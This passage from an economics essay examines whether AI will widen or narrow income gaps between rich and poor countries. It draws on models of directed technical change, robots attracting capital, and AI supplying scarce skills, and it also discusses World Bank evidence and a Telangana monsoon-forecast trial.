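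N_H and N_L are the numbers of machine types that exist for skilled and unskilled workers, and Z is how much more a skilled worker produces than an unskilled one with equally good machines. If σ is above 1, the market-size effect outweighs the price effect, and more graduates make it more profitable to invent for graduates. Inventors keep developing the more profitable kind until the two profits are equal, which happens when N_H/N_L = (ZH/L)^(σ−1). Putting this machine mix into the formula for the skill premium gives its long-run value:

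w_H/w_L = Z^(σ−1) · (H/L)^(σ−2)

Once inventors have responded, more graduates *raise* the premium instead of lowering it if σ is above 2. (The threshold is lower if past research on machines for skilled workers makes further research of that kind cheaper.)

| σ | Change in premium when H/L doubles, technology fixed | Change after inventors respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −39% | −34% |
| 2.0 | −29% | none |
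| 2.25 | −27% | +19% |
| 2.6 | −23% | +52% |
| 4.0 | −16% | +300% |

This could explain the American pay data. The surge of graduates in the 1970s lowered their wage premium at first, but it also gave firms a reason to develop technology for graduates, and the premium then rose. However, the explanation requires the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers (σ) to be above 2, and Katz and Murphy estimated it at 1.41.

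Gancia, Müller and Zilibotti (2011), in *Structural Development Accounting*, inferred σ from American data. Between 1970 and 2000 the number of college graduates per non-graduate about doubled, from 0.21 to 0.43, while the college premium rose from 1.57 to 1.88. The long-run formula reproduces this when σ is 2.25. This value assumes that inventors' response caused the entire rise in the premium, so σ is lower if anything else contributed. Havranek and colleagues' mean of 4 fits this version of the theory badly, because it implies that doubling the number of graduates per non-graduate would quadruple the premium.

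### Why free access to technology is not enough

In the early 1960s the American company Cummins Engine set up ventures to make the same truck engine in Japan, with Komatsu, and in India, with Kirloskar. The Japanese plant soon matched American quality and costs. Costs at the Indian plant were 3.5 to 4.1 times as high as in the United States. Acemoglu and Zilibotti (2001), in *Productivity Differences*, blame a lack of technical skills among the Indian workers. A comparison of two factories can't separate the effect of skills from that of other differences between Japan and India, but the case illustrates their theory that a country with access to all the world's technology can still gain little from it.

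In their model, an economy makes goods numbered from 0 to 1. Firms can make each good with unskilled workers and machines built for them, or with skilled workers and a different set of machines. Unskilled workers have the advantage in low-numbered goods and skilled workers in high-numbered ones, so each country has a cut-off good above which its firms use skilled workers. Workers are more productive when more types of machine are available for them to use.

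Only the North invents. The South copies every machine at almost no cost and pays the inventors nothing, so inventors consider only what Northern firms will buy. When each country assigns its workers to goods in the most profitable way, its output is proportional to:

Y ∝ [(N_L L)^(1/2) + (N_H Z H)^(1/2)]²

This is the standard production function with σ equal to 2. Inventors have no reason to switch from one kind of machine to the other when

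N_H/N_L = Z H_N/L_N

where H_N and L_N are the North's skilled and unskilled workers. For a given number of machine types, this mix gives the North its highest possible output. The South's workers don't appear in the equation.

Suppose the North has one skilled worker for every unskilled worker, the South has one for every ten, and Z is 1.5. Northern inventors then develop 1.5 times as many types of machine for skilled workers as for unskilled workers. With N_L set to 1, output per worker is (1 + 1.5)²/2 = 3.13 in the North and (√10 + 1.5)²/11 = 1.98 in the South, or 63 percent of the Northern level. If the South had the same total number of machine types in the mix that suits it best, its output per worker would be 2.61, or 84 percent of the Northern level. Of the 37-point gap, 16 points therefore come from the South having fewer skilled workers and 21 from its machines being designed for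 the North's workforce.

The loss comes from goods in the middle of the range. The North uses unskilled workers for the first 40 percent of goods, while the South uses them for the first 68 percent because it is short of skilled workers. For the goods in between, Northern firms use skilled workers with good machines, and Southern firms use unskilled workers with machines that no one has improved for making those goods. Physical productivity is the same in both places for all other goods.

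In Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model, trade between the two regions raises the price of what skilled workers make, because skilled workers are scarcer in the world as a whole than in the North. Northern inventors then concentrate even more on machines for skilled workers. The South stops using unskilled workers to make the goods in the middle of the range, and the TFP gap disappears. But the gap in output per worker grows, because the new technology favours skilled workers and the North has more of them. A projection based only on TFP would therefore show convergence while the income gap widened.

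### Testing the mismatch

Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model predicts that poor countries are least behind in the most advanced industries. Skilled workers are scarce in poor countries, so the goods these workers make sell for more there, which raises their industries' measured productivity.

Acemoglu and Zilibotti tested this on 27 manufacturing industries in 22 countries, eight of them poor, using United Nations data for around 1990. They ranked industries by the share of American employees who were not production workers, a rough measure of skill. In the nine least skill-intensive industries, such as clothing and furniture, TFP in the poor countries averaged 22 percent of the US level. It averaged about 27 percent in the middle nine and 30 percent in the nine most skill-intensive, such as machinery and chemicals. The rich countries showed no such pattern relative to the United States, which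 also fits the theory, since their supply of skilled workers is similar to that of the United States.

The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. India, Indonesia and Ecuador showed no significant relationship. When Acemoglu and Zilibotti weighted industries by employment, which gives India a large influence, the overall relationship remained statistically significant only when they left India out. Taken literally, the model also predicts that poor countries have higher measured TFP than the North in skill-intensive industries, but they were far behind in all of them. Part of that shortfall is a measurement problem, because counting office staff as skilled hides most of the difference in schooling. About 70 percent of the American labour force had a high-school education, compared with 15 percent in these eight countries.

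More importantly, the test doesn't show that inventors design for the North. Acemoglu and Zilibotti acknowledge that other models with several industries and skill levels would predict the same pattern, as long as all countries use the same technology.

Their second exercise addresses the direction of invention more directly. They put each country's capital and schooling into the model and calculated output per worker in 79 poorer countries relative to the United States. They then changed which countries' workers the inventors designed technology for.

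| Assumption about technology | Average output per worker in poorer countries (US = 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard model with no skill bias | 41 |
| Machines suited to the average poorer country | 46 |
| Machines suited to the average rich country | 31 |
| Machines suited to the United States | 28 |
| Actual data | 21 |

The paper gives the actual figure as 21 percent in one place and 19 percent in another. Assuming that inventors design for American workers makes the model fit the data much better, and Acemoglu and Zilibotti conclude that mismatch could account for a third to a half of the TFP gap. They treat this as an upper bound because the exercise leaves out every other reason for low productivity.

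The table counts anyone with some secondary schooling as skilled. When only people with higher education count, the standard model predicts 45 percent and the mismatch model predicts 38, so the mismatch explains much less. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the results to AI, which may depend more on college-level skills than on secondary schooling.

### When adopting technology is costly

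The model assumes that every country uses the same mix of machines, which Caselli and Coleman's results contradict.

Gancia and Zilibotti made the model more realistic by charging the South for adoption. The further a country is behind in a type of technology, the less it costs to adopt the next piece, and a parameter ξ (xi) measures how quickly the cost falls. A high ξ means low barriers. Southern firms adopt whatever is profitable given local skills, so their machine mix depends on both regions:

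N_H/N_L in the South = [(Z H_S/L_S) · (Z H_N/L_N)^(σξ)]^((σ−1)/(1+σξ))

If ξ is zero, the South develops technology to suit its own workers. If ξ is very large, it uses the North's. In between, its technology reflects a weighted average of the logarithms of the two regions' skill supplies, with a weight of σξ/(1+σξ) on the North's. Gancia, Müller and Zilibotti estimated ξ for the year 2000 at about 2.4 in sub-Saharan Africa and 4 in other countries outside the OECD. With σ at 2.25, these estimates imply a weight on American skills of 84 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 90 percent in the other countries, so firms in both groups use technology that mostly reflects the education of Americans.

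This brings the theory closer to Caselli and Coleman's finding, but the theory still implies a smaller difference between North and South. With σ at 2 and ξ at about 2.5, a tenfold difference in relative skill supply makes the North's technology about 1.5 times as skill-biased as the South's, whereas Caselli and Coleman's method gives about four times.

Gancia and colleagues then removed the adoption barriers in their model and let investment adjust. Output per worker in the average non-OECD country rose from 19 to 61 percent of the US level, closing about half the gap. The skill premium there rose by 25 percent because the newly available technology suits skilled workers. Gancia and Zilibotti suggest that this is one reason barriers exist. Unskilled workers and established firms can lose from foreign technology and may lobby against it, although shutting it out can make everyone in the country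 poorer in the long run.

The model implies, implausibly, that in 2000 China and India had better technology for unskilled work than the United States did, because their markets for it were so large. Gancia and colleagues doubt this result themselves and think the model may exaggerate the market-size effect. A decade later, Zilibotti nevertheless argued in *Should Appropriate Technology Be Revived?* (2022) that mismatch matters even more than adoption barriers. If he is right, more schooling in a poor country makes workers more productive and also makes foreign technology more useful.

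How much this mismatch matters depends on σ. It disappears as σ approaches 1, because a technology that favours one group no longer changes that group's relative value. Jerzmanowski and Tamura (2017), in *Directed Technological Change & Cross-Country Income Differences*, fitted a similar model to 146 countries with two values of σ. With σ at 1.6, physical capital and education explained almost 70 percent of the variation in output per worker in 2010, while with σ at 2.6, barriers to technology explained almost 80 percent of it.

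When σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and unskilled workers, is low, firms can't easily use unskilled workers in place of graduates, so a shortage of graduates is enough to keep a country poor. This favours spending on schools. If σ is high, a country with few graduates could still produce a lot, so something else must be stopping it, which favours removing barriers. Jerzmanowski and Tamura prefer a σ of 2.6, partly because their model can't explain the rising American skill premium at 1.6.

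With either value, they find that after 1950 the best available technology improved much faster for college-educated workers than for others. Poor countries adopted much of it, and their few graduates became more productive. But total output grew slowly because technology had hardly improved for most of their workers. Similarly, a country could have excellent AI-assisted lawyers and engineers and still see little change in average income.

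### Evidence from crop pests

The best direct evidence that inventors neglect poor countries' needs comes from farming. *Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2022) reports that the United States carries out about 25 percent of the world's research and development, while Africa and South Asia together account for 3.6 percent. This concentration can hurt poor countries when inventions work less well outside the places they were designed for. For example, a maize variety bred to resist an American insect is less useful where a different insect eats the crop.

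Moscona and Sastry used differences in crop pests and diseases to measure how poorly the technology of research-intensive countries suits each crop in every other country. Their patent data show that inventors work on local problems (reproduced in Verhoogen 2022). Countries had 1.7 local patents for each pest or disease present there and 0.1 for each one absent. Moscona and Sastry also found that new plant varieties spread less between countries with different pests. A one-standard-deviation increase in pest mismatch was associated with a half-standard-deviation fall in a crop's output (Moscona 2023). Moscona and Sastry attribute 15 to 20 percent of differences in agricultural productivity between countries to inappropriate technology.

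This is a more convincing test than the one on manufacturing, because where pests live depends much more on ecology than on income. The estimated effect is also smaller than the third to a half that Acemoglu and Zilibotti suggested. However, the test provides no evidence about skills, and software has no natural equivalent of a pest that lives in Kenya but not in Iowa, though language may come closest.

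### Is AI designed for rich countries?

Acemoglu (2022) argued that technology is becoming more inappropriate for developing countries because firms can now direct research more precisely, the gap in relevant skills has grown, and the United States has moved towards production technology that replaces workers, a tendency that AI is making worse. A country with plenty of cheap labour gains little from a machine that mainly saves labour. But this argument is about where AI is heading, and the evidence on whom AI developers design for is much thinner than the evidence on crops.

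The market-size effect depends more on money than on the number of users. If an AI tool saves 10 percent of a worker's time, it is worth about $10,000 a year to the employer of an American programmer paid $100,000, and about $200 to the employer of a clerk paid $2,000. A developer that charges both employers the same fraction of that value would need 50 million clerks to earn as much as it does from one million programmers.

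Actual prices differ by less than this but in the same direction. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, in India for 399 rupees (a little under $5) a month, when its standard American subscription cost $20. User counts therefore overstate how much poor countries contribute to developers' income. Revenue by country would be a better measure, although a multinational may buy AI in New York for its staff in Manila. The Indian subscription also shows that developers will adapt a product for a poorer market if it is large enough.

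The mix of training data also suggests that AI is designed for workers in rich countries. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a mix of roughly 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent computer code and 8 percent multilingual text. The small multilingual share partly reflects what is available online. The emphasis on code and mathematics is more deliberate, and it matches the products, since coding assistants were among the first AI tools that companies paid for in large numbers.

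In much of Africa and South Asia, educated people are far more likely than others to read English. A model that works best in English would therefore be skill-biased in Bihar, though not in Ohio, where less-skilled workers generally speak English too.

The main objection to all this is that a language model isn't a machine for one skill group. Acemoglu and Zilibotti's results depend on inventors having to choose between machines for skilled workers and machines for unskilled workers. The same model can help a programmer find a bug and a shopkeeper write to a supplier, and a developer that improves it for one often improves it for the other. In the earlier example, where the South starts at 63 percent of the North's output per worker, the difference this makes is easy to calculate:

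| What AI makes 50% better | North's output | South's output | South's output per worker (North = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for skilled workers | +29% | +15% | 56 |
| Machines for both groups | +50% | +50% | 63 |
| Machines for unskilled workers | +19% | +33% | 71 |

The South gains in every case, and it falls further behind only if AI mostly improves the tools of skilled workers.

General models also weaken the market-size effect, which depends on the fixed cost of inventing something for a particular group. Suppose 500,000 rural health workers could each generate $2 a year in revenue for an advice tool. Nobody would spend $50 million to develop it from scratch for a market of $1 million a year. If a general model already exists and adapting it costs $500,000, the revenue would cover that cost in six months, ignoring running costs. The model can be useful to these health workers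 even if American customers paid for its development.

I find this objection persuasive for the underlying models and less so for what firms build on them.

A bank or a hospital needs software that connects a model to its records, follows local rules and suits its staff. Firms will develop that software first for the customers who pay most. Developers also judge progress largely by tests of programming, mathematics and science, so even a general model may improve fastest at skilled work.

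Zilibotti left open whether technology for services transfers between countries more easily than technology for factories, and whether it matters that China has become a major innovator. In his model with Acemoglu it would matter, because inventors who sell to a less educated workforce develop more machines for unskilled workers. Acemoglu and Zilibotti suggest that international organisations could pay for suitable technology for users who are too poor to attract inventors. Adapting an existing AI model should cost these organisations far less than inventing a new machine.

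## AI that replaces labour and draws capital to rich countries

AI may do a job itself instead of helping the person who does it. The employer's savings then depend on the worker's wage. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund paper, models a rich country and a poor one that can both buy the same machines at the same price. In the model, the poor country falls further behind, and under some assumptions its output drops. The 2022 journal version keeps these conclusions.

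Alonso and colleagues use "robots" for any capital that substitutes closely for labour, including AI software. Output is

Y = A · K^α · X^(1−α)

where K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, and X combines the work of people and robots:

X = [e^(1/σ_R) · L^((σ_R−1)/σ_R) + (1−e)^(1/σ_R) · (bZ)^((σ_R−1)/σ_R)]^(σ_R/(σ_R−1))

L is the number of workers, Z the number of robots, b the productivity of a robot, and e the weight on labour. The elasticity σ_R measures how easily robots replace workers and is distinct from the σ between graduates and other workers. The two countries differ only in A, their total factor productivity. Alonso and colleagues set A so that the rich country's GDP per head is 15 times the poor country's, roughly the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Robots initially account for 4 percent of income in the rich country. b then doubles in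 both countries.

### Why high wages attract robots

Suppose a machine costs $10,000 a year and does one clerk's work. It saves an employer $40,000 where clerks earn $50,000, and it loses $7,000 where they earn $3,000. In the model this produces a simple relation:

robots per worker, rich ÷ poor = (wage, rich ÷ poor)^σ_R

If σ_R is above 1, robots take a larger share of income in the rich country, which therefore gains more when they improve. Let s be the robots' share of what firms spend on robots and labour together, initially 6.2 percent in the rich country. In the long run savers' patience fixes the return on capital, so doubling b halves the cost of robot work and multiplies s by 2^(σ_R−1). Output rises by a factor of

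[(1−s) ÷ (1−2^(σ_R−1)·s)]^(σ_R/(σ_R−1))

Solving the model with its published parameters gives these long-run effects:

| σ_R | Robots per worker before, rich ÷ poor | GDP gain, rich country | GDP gain, poor country | Income ratio after (15 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5% | 5% | 15.0 |
| 1.65 | 80 | 10% | 1.7% | 16.2 |
| 2 | 200 | 15% | 0.9% | 17.0 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 39% | 0.1% | 20.8 |

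Nobody ends up poorer in this version. Wages rise in both countries because more robots make it worth building more ordinary capital, which also makes workers more productive. But at σ_R = 3, wages rise by 12 percent in the rich country and by almost nothing in the poor one. Middle-income countries also fall behind, since a country with a third of the rich country's income would gain only about 4 percent.

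The size of the divergence depends almost entirely on σ_R, and the evidence for its value is thin. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1 percent higher manufacturing wage was associated with 1.65 percent more industrial robots per worker. When Alonso and colleagues compared changes over time instead, the slope was barely above 1 with Iran, Argentina and Greece included and about 3 without them. They treat these slopes as rough guides to σ_R, but high-wage countries may have more robots simply because they have more car factories, which use a lot of them. The gap in robot use is also not permanent. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 percent in 2010 to almost 24 percent in 2016, largely because of China.

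The model also gives strange results when the improvement is large. If b quadruples instead of doubling, the rich country's long-run output rises by 55 percent at σ_R = 2 but becomes more than 400 times as large at σ_R = 3. With a slightly larger improvement, robots could produce enough to pay for ever more robots, and growth would never stop. A fourfold improvement is not an extreme assumption for AI, so the 39 percent should not be read as a forecast.

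Even if AI replaces professionals before clerks or factory workers, it still saves more in rich countries, because a lawyer in a poor country usually earns less than one in a rich country. The difference is smaller than for unskilled work, though, because skill premiums are higher in poor countries.

### Capital leaves the poor country

The table compares conditions before robots improve with those long afterwards. During the transition, the rich country needs a lot of money to build robots and the ordinary capital that goes with them. If capital can cross borders, savers in the poor country lend to the rich one, where returns have jumped. Economists call this flow "uphill" because in simple theory capital moves the other way, to countries that have little of it.

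Higher interest rates then make investment at home more expensive. If the interest rate rose permanently from 4.2 to 5.2 percent in an economy with almost no robots and the model's other parameters, the stock of ordinary capital would eventually shrink by about 15 percent, and output and wages would each fall by about 5 percent.

In the simulation, b doubles over four years. At σ_R = 3, GDP in the poor country falls at first and its capital stock stays below the starting level for a long time. Wages drop in both countries, but further and for longer in the poor one. Closing the poor country's borders to capital prevents most of this. The closure hardly affects the rich country, where interest rates jump nearly as much either way, because the poor country has little to lend.

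However, closing the borders would deprive people in the poor country of almost all their long-run gain in consumption. With open borders, they end up owning claims on robots abroad, and the interest lets them consume more than their country produces. In the terms used earlier, open borders lower the poor country's GDP for a time and later raise its GNI above its GDP. In the model, a single household does all the saving in each country, so the results don't show who receives the interest. In practice, people with savings would collect it while people who live on wages bore the losses, unless the government invested on everyone's behalf.

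Other models differ on how much this channel matters. *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) divides the world into 17 regions, each of which automates when it is profitable. World interest rates barely change, which would give investors little reason to move capital out of poor countries, yet the gaps in GDP per head between regions still change a lot. A developing country can also be harmed without losing capital. In the model in *Robots at Work in Developing Countries* (García, González and Rivera, 2020), the country's firms quickly replace medium- and low-skilled workers to stay competitive, and output is lower for the first decades before productivity gains reverse the loss.

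Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about closed borders. In their model, countries behind in AI need foreign money and equipment to adopt it. Political barriers to investment make AI more expensive for these countries, which lose more than the leaders do. The two models differ in which way capital flows, and a barrier protects a country that would otherwise lose capital but harms one that would otherwise receive it.

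### Where the money went in 2025

AI investment is concentrated in rich countries. An IMF blog post from January 2026 described an investment boom centred on the United States, as reported in NTD's *IMF Raises 2026 US Growth Forecast to 2.4 Percent*. Foreign companies announced more than $270 billion of data-centre projects in 2025, over a fifth of the value of all new cross-border projects, according to preliminary United Nations figures published by the digital trade partnership eTrade for all.

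UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) breaks foreign investment down by type of country. The value of newly announced projects rose by 19 percent in developed economies and fell by 18 percent in developing ones. Foreign direct investment that actually arrived shows a milder difference:

| Income group | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,029 | 1,119 | +9% |
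| Upper middle | 337 | 345 | +2% |
| Lower middle | 147 | 140 | −5% |
| Low | 18 | 20 | +10% |

The poorest group did better than the model would predict, although it started from a very low level. Flows through financial centres also inflate the figure for high-income countries.

These numbers count only what foreign companies invest in a country, not what its own savers send abroad, so they are a poor test of whether capital is flowing from poor countries to rich ones. The current account is a better test because it shows whether a country is, on balance, lending to the rest of the world (a surplus) or borrowing from it (a deficit). According to the IMF's *Rising Global Imbalances Underscore Need to Confront Domestic Distortions* (2026), the American deficit was still by far the world's largest in 2025, at about 0.9 percent of world GDP, but it narrowed by $69 billion. If AI were drawing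 more of the world's savings into the United States, the deficit should have grown.

China's surplus grew by about $300 billion, the largest increase since at least 2000. A surplus means lending abroad, so in a sense capital is flowing from a middle-income country to richer ones. But China builds AI itself and is not much like the poor country in the model. The United States also borrows for reasons other than AI. In a working paper for the Brookings Institution, Milesi Ferretti (2026) attributes the strength of American demand to pandemic stimulus and loose fiscal policy as well as to the AI boom.

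The evidence supports the claim that AI investment goes mainly to rich countries, but there is little sign so far that this has reduced investment in poor countries. A small effect could still exist, because the model compares poor countries' investment with what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The model also has only one good, so it leaves out the gains to countries that sell chips and servers for data centres elsewhere. According to the IMF post, the American boom was raising Asia's technology exports.

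### When AI lowers the price of what poor countries sell

The poor country's loss becomes permanent only when Alonso and colleagues add two kinds of worker and two goods to their model. In this version, skilled workers are 30 percent of the workforce in the rich country and 2 percent in the poor one. Robots replace only unskilled workers and complement skilled ones.

Dividing workers into skilled and unskilled while keeping a single good makes the divergence smaller. At σ_R = 3 the rich country gains about 23 percent instead of 39, because its supply of skilled workers is fixed and they become more expensive as the number of robots grows. Solving this version shows that skilled wages there rise by the same 23 percent, while unskilled wages fall by about 5 percent. This raises the skill premium, so AI of this kind is skill-biased.

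The two goods differ in how much skill they need. Skilled workers receive 35 percent of income in one sector and 25 percent in the other, and the poor country makes only the good that needs less skill. When robots improve, demand for unskilled labour falls and unskilled wages drop. The low-skill good gets cheaper relative to the high-skill one, which worsens the poor country's terms of trade. Machines and buildings come from the high-skill sector, so each unit of exports buys less of them and the country invests less.

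Even a small price change can outweigh the benefit of better robots. In a country with almost no robots, a 5 percent fall in the price of exports relative to machines would cut the quantity of long-run output by about 3 percent and its value by about 8 percent. The direct gain from better robots is only about a tenth of a percent at σ_R = 3. The poor country's GDP therefore falls permanently, while the rich country makes more of both goods.

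This result reverses if AI replaces skilled workers first. The high-skill good then becomes the cheaper one, and the poor country can buy more with its exports, as Alonso and colleagues note in a footnote. Two of them returned to the question after ChatGPT appeared, in *Technology's Bifurcated Bite* (Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri, 2023). That paper noted that generative AI was speeding up writing, legal analysis and programming, and that the least skilled users might benefit most. It concluded that the effects of generative AI could differ from those of earlier automation, which mostly replaced unskilled labour. If AI does replace skilled workers first, a country that sells clothes and buys software would get better terms of trade, as in the OECD's trade model, while one that exports office services would be much worse off.

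### The end of export-led growth?

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, fear that AI will stop poor countries from becoming rich in the way others have. They call an innovation labour-saving if it reduces demand for labour at existing wages, so that wages fall. This is stricter than Hicks's definition, which requires only that capital gain relative to labour. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022), in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, use "capital-biased" for innovations that meet only Hicks's definition.

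In the basic model, a poor country owns only labour and sells what its workers make to the rest of the world, which combines it with capital. World output is K^α · L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is labour, and workers receive a share 1−α of it. Automation raises α. Suppose α rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the world has two units of capital per worker. World output rises by 7 percent, but labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, so the poor country's income falls by 11 percent. With eight units of capital per worker, output would rise by 23 percent and the poor country's income by 3 percent. Workers lose unless capital is abundant enough for the extra output to make up for their smaller share.

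The loss may not last, because people respond by accumulating capital. If the interest rate eventually returns to its old level, wages end up higher than before. But this requires capital and labour to be the only inputs. If land or natural resources are scarce, their owners can take all the gains, and workers can be permanently worse off.

Korinek and Stiglitz see a danger beyond lower export prices. South Korea and other East Asian countries began by exporting cheap manufactured goods, which gave them jobs, foreign currency and tax revenue, and their firms learned to make more complex products. If machines make cheap labour less valuable, factories may return to rich countries, and poor countries would lose the chance to learn as well as the wages. Poor countries may also find it harder to catch up on knowledge, because private companies hold much of the knowledge about AI and much of the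 data it needs.

This argument depends heavily on what workers and firms learn from production. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, production also moves to the rich country, but this does no special harm because workers and firms learn nothing from any industry. Korinek and Stiglitz use equations to show that AI can make a labour-rich country poorer, but they go further than the equations when they write that growth led solely by labour-intensive manufactured exports "will no longer be available as a strategy". They accept that AI could also raise demand for labour by assisting workers, and that China may have changed enough to be among the winners.

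Korinek and Stiglitz reason that a government can tax the winners from a technology to compensate the losers when both live in its country, but not when the winners live abroad, and no world government exists to do it instead. They therefore want international rules that let countries tax digital transactions within their borders, and a global minimum tax on capital, which might also encourage inventions that use more labour. They also want competition policy that reaches across borders, intellectual property rules that suit poorer countries, and a say for those countries in how the world regulates data.

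Rich countries would have to agree to most of that. On its own, a poor country can tax land and monopoly profits more heavily, and use the records of ride-hailing and other platforms to collect taxes from businesses that used to escape them. It can spend the revenue on schools and infrastructure, which employ many people now and make AI more useful later. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest steering technology towards farming and services instead of relying on factories.

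Alonso and colleagues put more weight on raising productivity and skills. In their model, a more productive country pays higher wages, which makes robots worth buying, so reforms that were already worthwhile bring a larger return as robots improve. But they admit that these improvements in productivity and skills are hard to achieve, and warn that without them Africa's fast-growing workforce could become a burden instead of an advantage.

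## AI as a supply of the skills poor countries lack

In Alonso and colleagues' model, the poor country falls behind because robots replace unskilled workers, who are abundant there. If AI instead mainly does the work of doctors, engineers and managers, similar reasoning implies that the income gap should narrow. These workers are scarcest in poor countries, so AI that can stand in for them should add most there.

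### AI as extra skilled workers

Suppose AI does exactly what skilled workers do, so that A units of AI per person simply add to the skilled workforce:

Y = [√L + 2√(H + A)]²

This is the standard production function with σ = 2, where Y is income per person. Half of the North's workers are skilled (L = H = 0.5), but only a tenth of the South's are (L = 0.9, H = 0.1). Both countries have the same technology. Without AI, income is 4.5 in the North and 2.5 in the South.

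At the margin, a skilled worker adds output at a rate of 6 in the North and 10 in the South, where skilled workers are scarcer. The first small amount of AI is worth as much as the skilled labor it substitutes for, so it is worth more in the South. The table shows the effect of both countries using 0.5 units of AI per person. AI is free in this example, so each country keeps all of its extra output. The last column shows a different kind of AI, which produces nothing alone but doubles what each skilled worker produces.

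| | No AI | AI does skilled work itself | AI doubles each skilled worker's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, North | 4.50 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Income, South | 2.50 | 6.24 | 3.40 |
| Income ratio | 1.80 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| Skill premium, North | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Skill premium, South | 6.00 | 2.45 | 8.49 |
| Skilled wage, South | 10.00 | 6.45 | 16.49 |
| Unskilled wage, South | 1.67 | 2.63 | 1.94 |

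When AI does skilled work itself, income rises by 63 percent in the North and by 150 percent in the South. The South's unskilled workers earn 58 percent more, but its skilled workers lose more than a third of their pay because AI competes with them. These skilled workers also run the hospitals, ministries and universities that would have to adopt AI, and they may resist it, much as Gancia and Zilibotti expect the losers from foreign technology to lobby against it.

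AI that doubles each skilled worker's output is just as good for the North, but it widens the gap because the South has so few skilled workers for it to help. The function and σ are the same in both cases. The argument that AI narrows the gap therefore depends on AI doing skilled work where there are no skilled workers, rather than only making existing professionals better at their jobs.

The South's level of use also matters, but it doesn't have to match the North's. If the North uses 0.5 units per person, the South needs to use about 0.19, or 37 percent as much, to keep the ratio from rising above 1.80.

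The example's least realistic assumption is that both countries have the same technology. It implies that a doctor earns more in the South than in the North, whereas doctors in poor countries usually earn much less. One way to correct this is to make the South one-fifth as productive at everything. The income ratio then falls from 9.0 to 5.9, the same proportional narrowing as before, although the absolute gap grows from 4.0 to 6.1.

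Caselli and Coleman's results suggest a less favourable correction, in which the South is especially bad at using skilled work. In the earlier example with σ at 2, their method made skilled labour's relative productivity about four times as high in the rich country as in the poor one. With that handicap, the 2 in the South's equation becomes a 1, and AI lowers the income ratio only from 2.81 to 2.47. Whether AI would share this handicap depends on its cause. If Southern graduates have learned less, AI avoids the problem because its knowledge comes from elsewhere. If their employers are badly managed or lack equipment, those problems will make AI less productive too.

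### The World Bank's case

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is the fullest statement of the view that AI can supply missing skills. It argues that AI could do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century". Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, when the world average was 16.7. Primary schools have about 40 pupils per teacher in low-income countries and about 15 in high-income countries. Training a physician takes almost a decade, so a country that starts expanding its professional workforce today will wait a generation for the full results.

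The World Bank expects AI to ease shortages in several ways. AI can take over the expert part of a job, so that people with less training qualify for it. For example, a junior insurance officer might become a branch manager if AI handled risk and compliance. AI can also help a less-trained worker do a specialist's task, such as screening medical images. Both uses increase the skilled work a country can do with the graduates it has, like the AI in the middle column of the table. The World Bank also counts AI that helps existing professionals work faster, such as teachers who use it to mark homework, but this is closer to the AI in the last column.

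The World Bank accepts that professionals' pay could fall as more people become able to do their jobs. It expects a smaller fall in poor countries, or none, because demand for professional services should grow more there as supply increases. In the two-country example, σ determines how strongly demand responds. Raising it from 2 to 4 reduces the fall in the South's skilled wage from about 36 to 22 percent but does not eliminate it.

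The World Bank advises governments to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local languages, laws and equipment, and then advance to building frontier models. It considers the last step realistic for only a few countries. It emphasizes adapting most, because tools made elsewhere can give bad advice. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far more laboratory tests than local conditions justified.

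The World Bank also favours what it calls small AI, which includes models that run offline on a phone, models built for one narrow job, and large models that people can reach by voice call or text message from a basic phone. Nuru, an offline phone app, diagnosed diseased cassava leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers, who visit farms to give advice. For governments, the World Bank recommends prediction software in back offices ahead of chatbots for the public. Kenya's courts, for instance, use an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators.

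### What the field trials measured

The World Bank's best-known example comes from the Indian state of Telangana, where it reports that AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers as much as $560 each. Burlig, Jina and colleagues describe the experiment behind this claim in *The value of forecasts* (2025). They randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. They offered farmers a forecast of when the 2022 monsoon would arrive in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and nothing in the other 100. They surveyed five to ten farmers in each village.

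The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which uses a statistical method to find tipping points in climate data. The method counts as AI only under the World Bank's broad definition, which includes statistical prediction. The forecast gave farmers about 40 days' notice, enough time to change what they planted.

An early monsoon is good for crops, and the forecast was for an average one. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. Burlig and colleagues compared both groups with farmers who had the same expectations but received no forecast:

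| Effect of the forecast | Farmers who had expected early rain | Farmers who had expected late rain |
|---|---|---|
| Land farmed | −22% | +21% |
| Spending on inputs | −9% (imprecise) | +31% |
| Crop output | −25% | +22% (imprecise) |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$64 (imprecise) |

Farmers understood the forecast and acted on it, but farm profits didn't rise in either group. Burlig and colleagues think July floods, which the forecast did not cover, destroyed some of the extra crops. Even so, average food consumption per person was 7 percent higher in the forecast villages, and an overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant increase. Burlig and colleagues call their estimate of the effect on savings imprecise, so the $560 deserves little weight.

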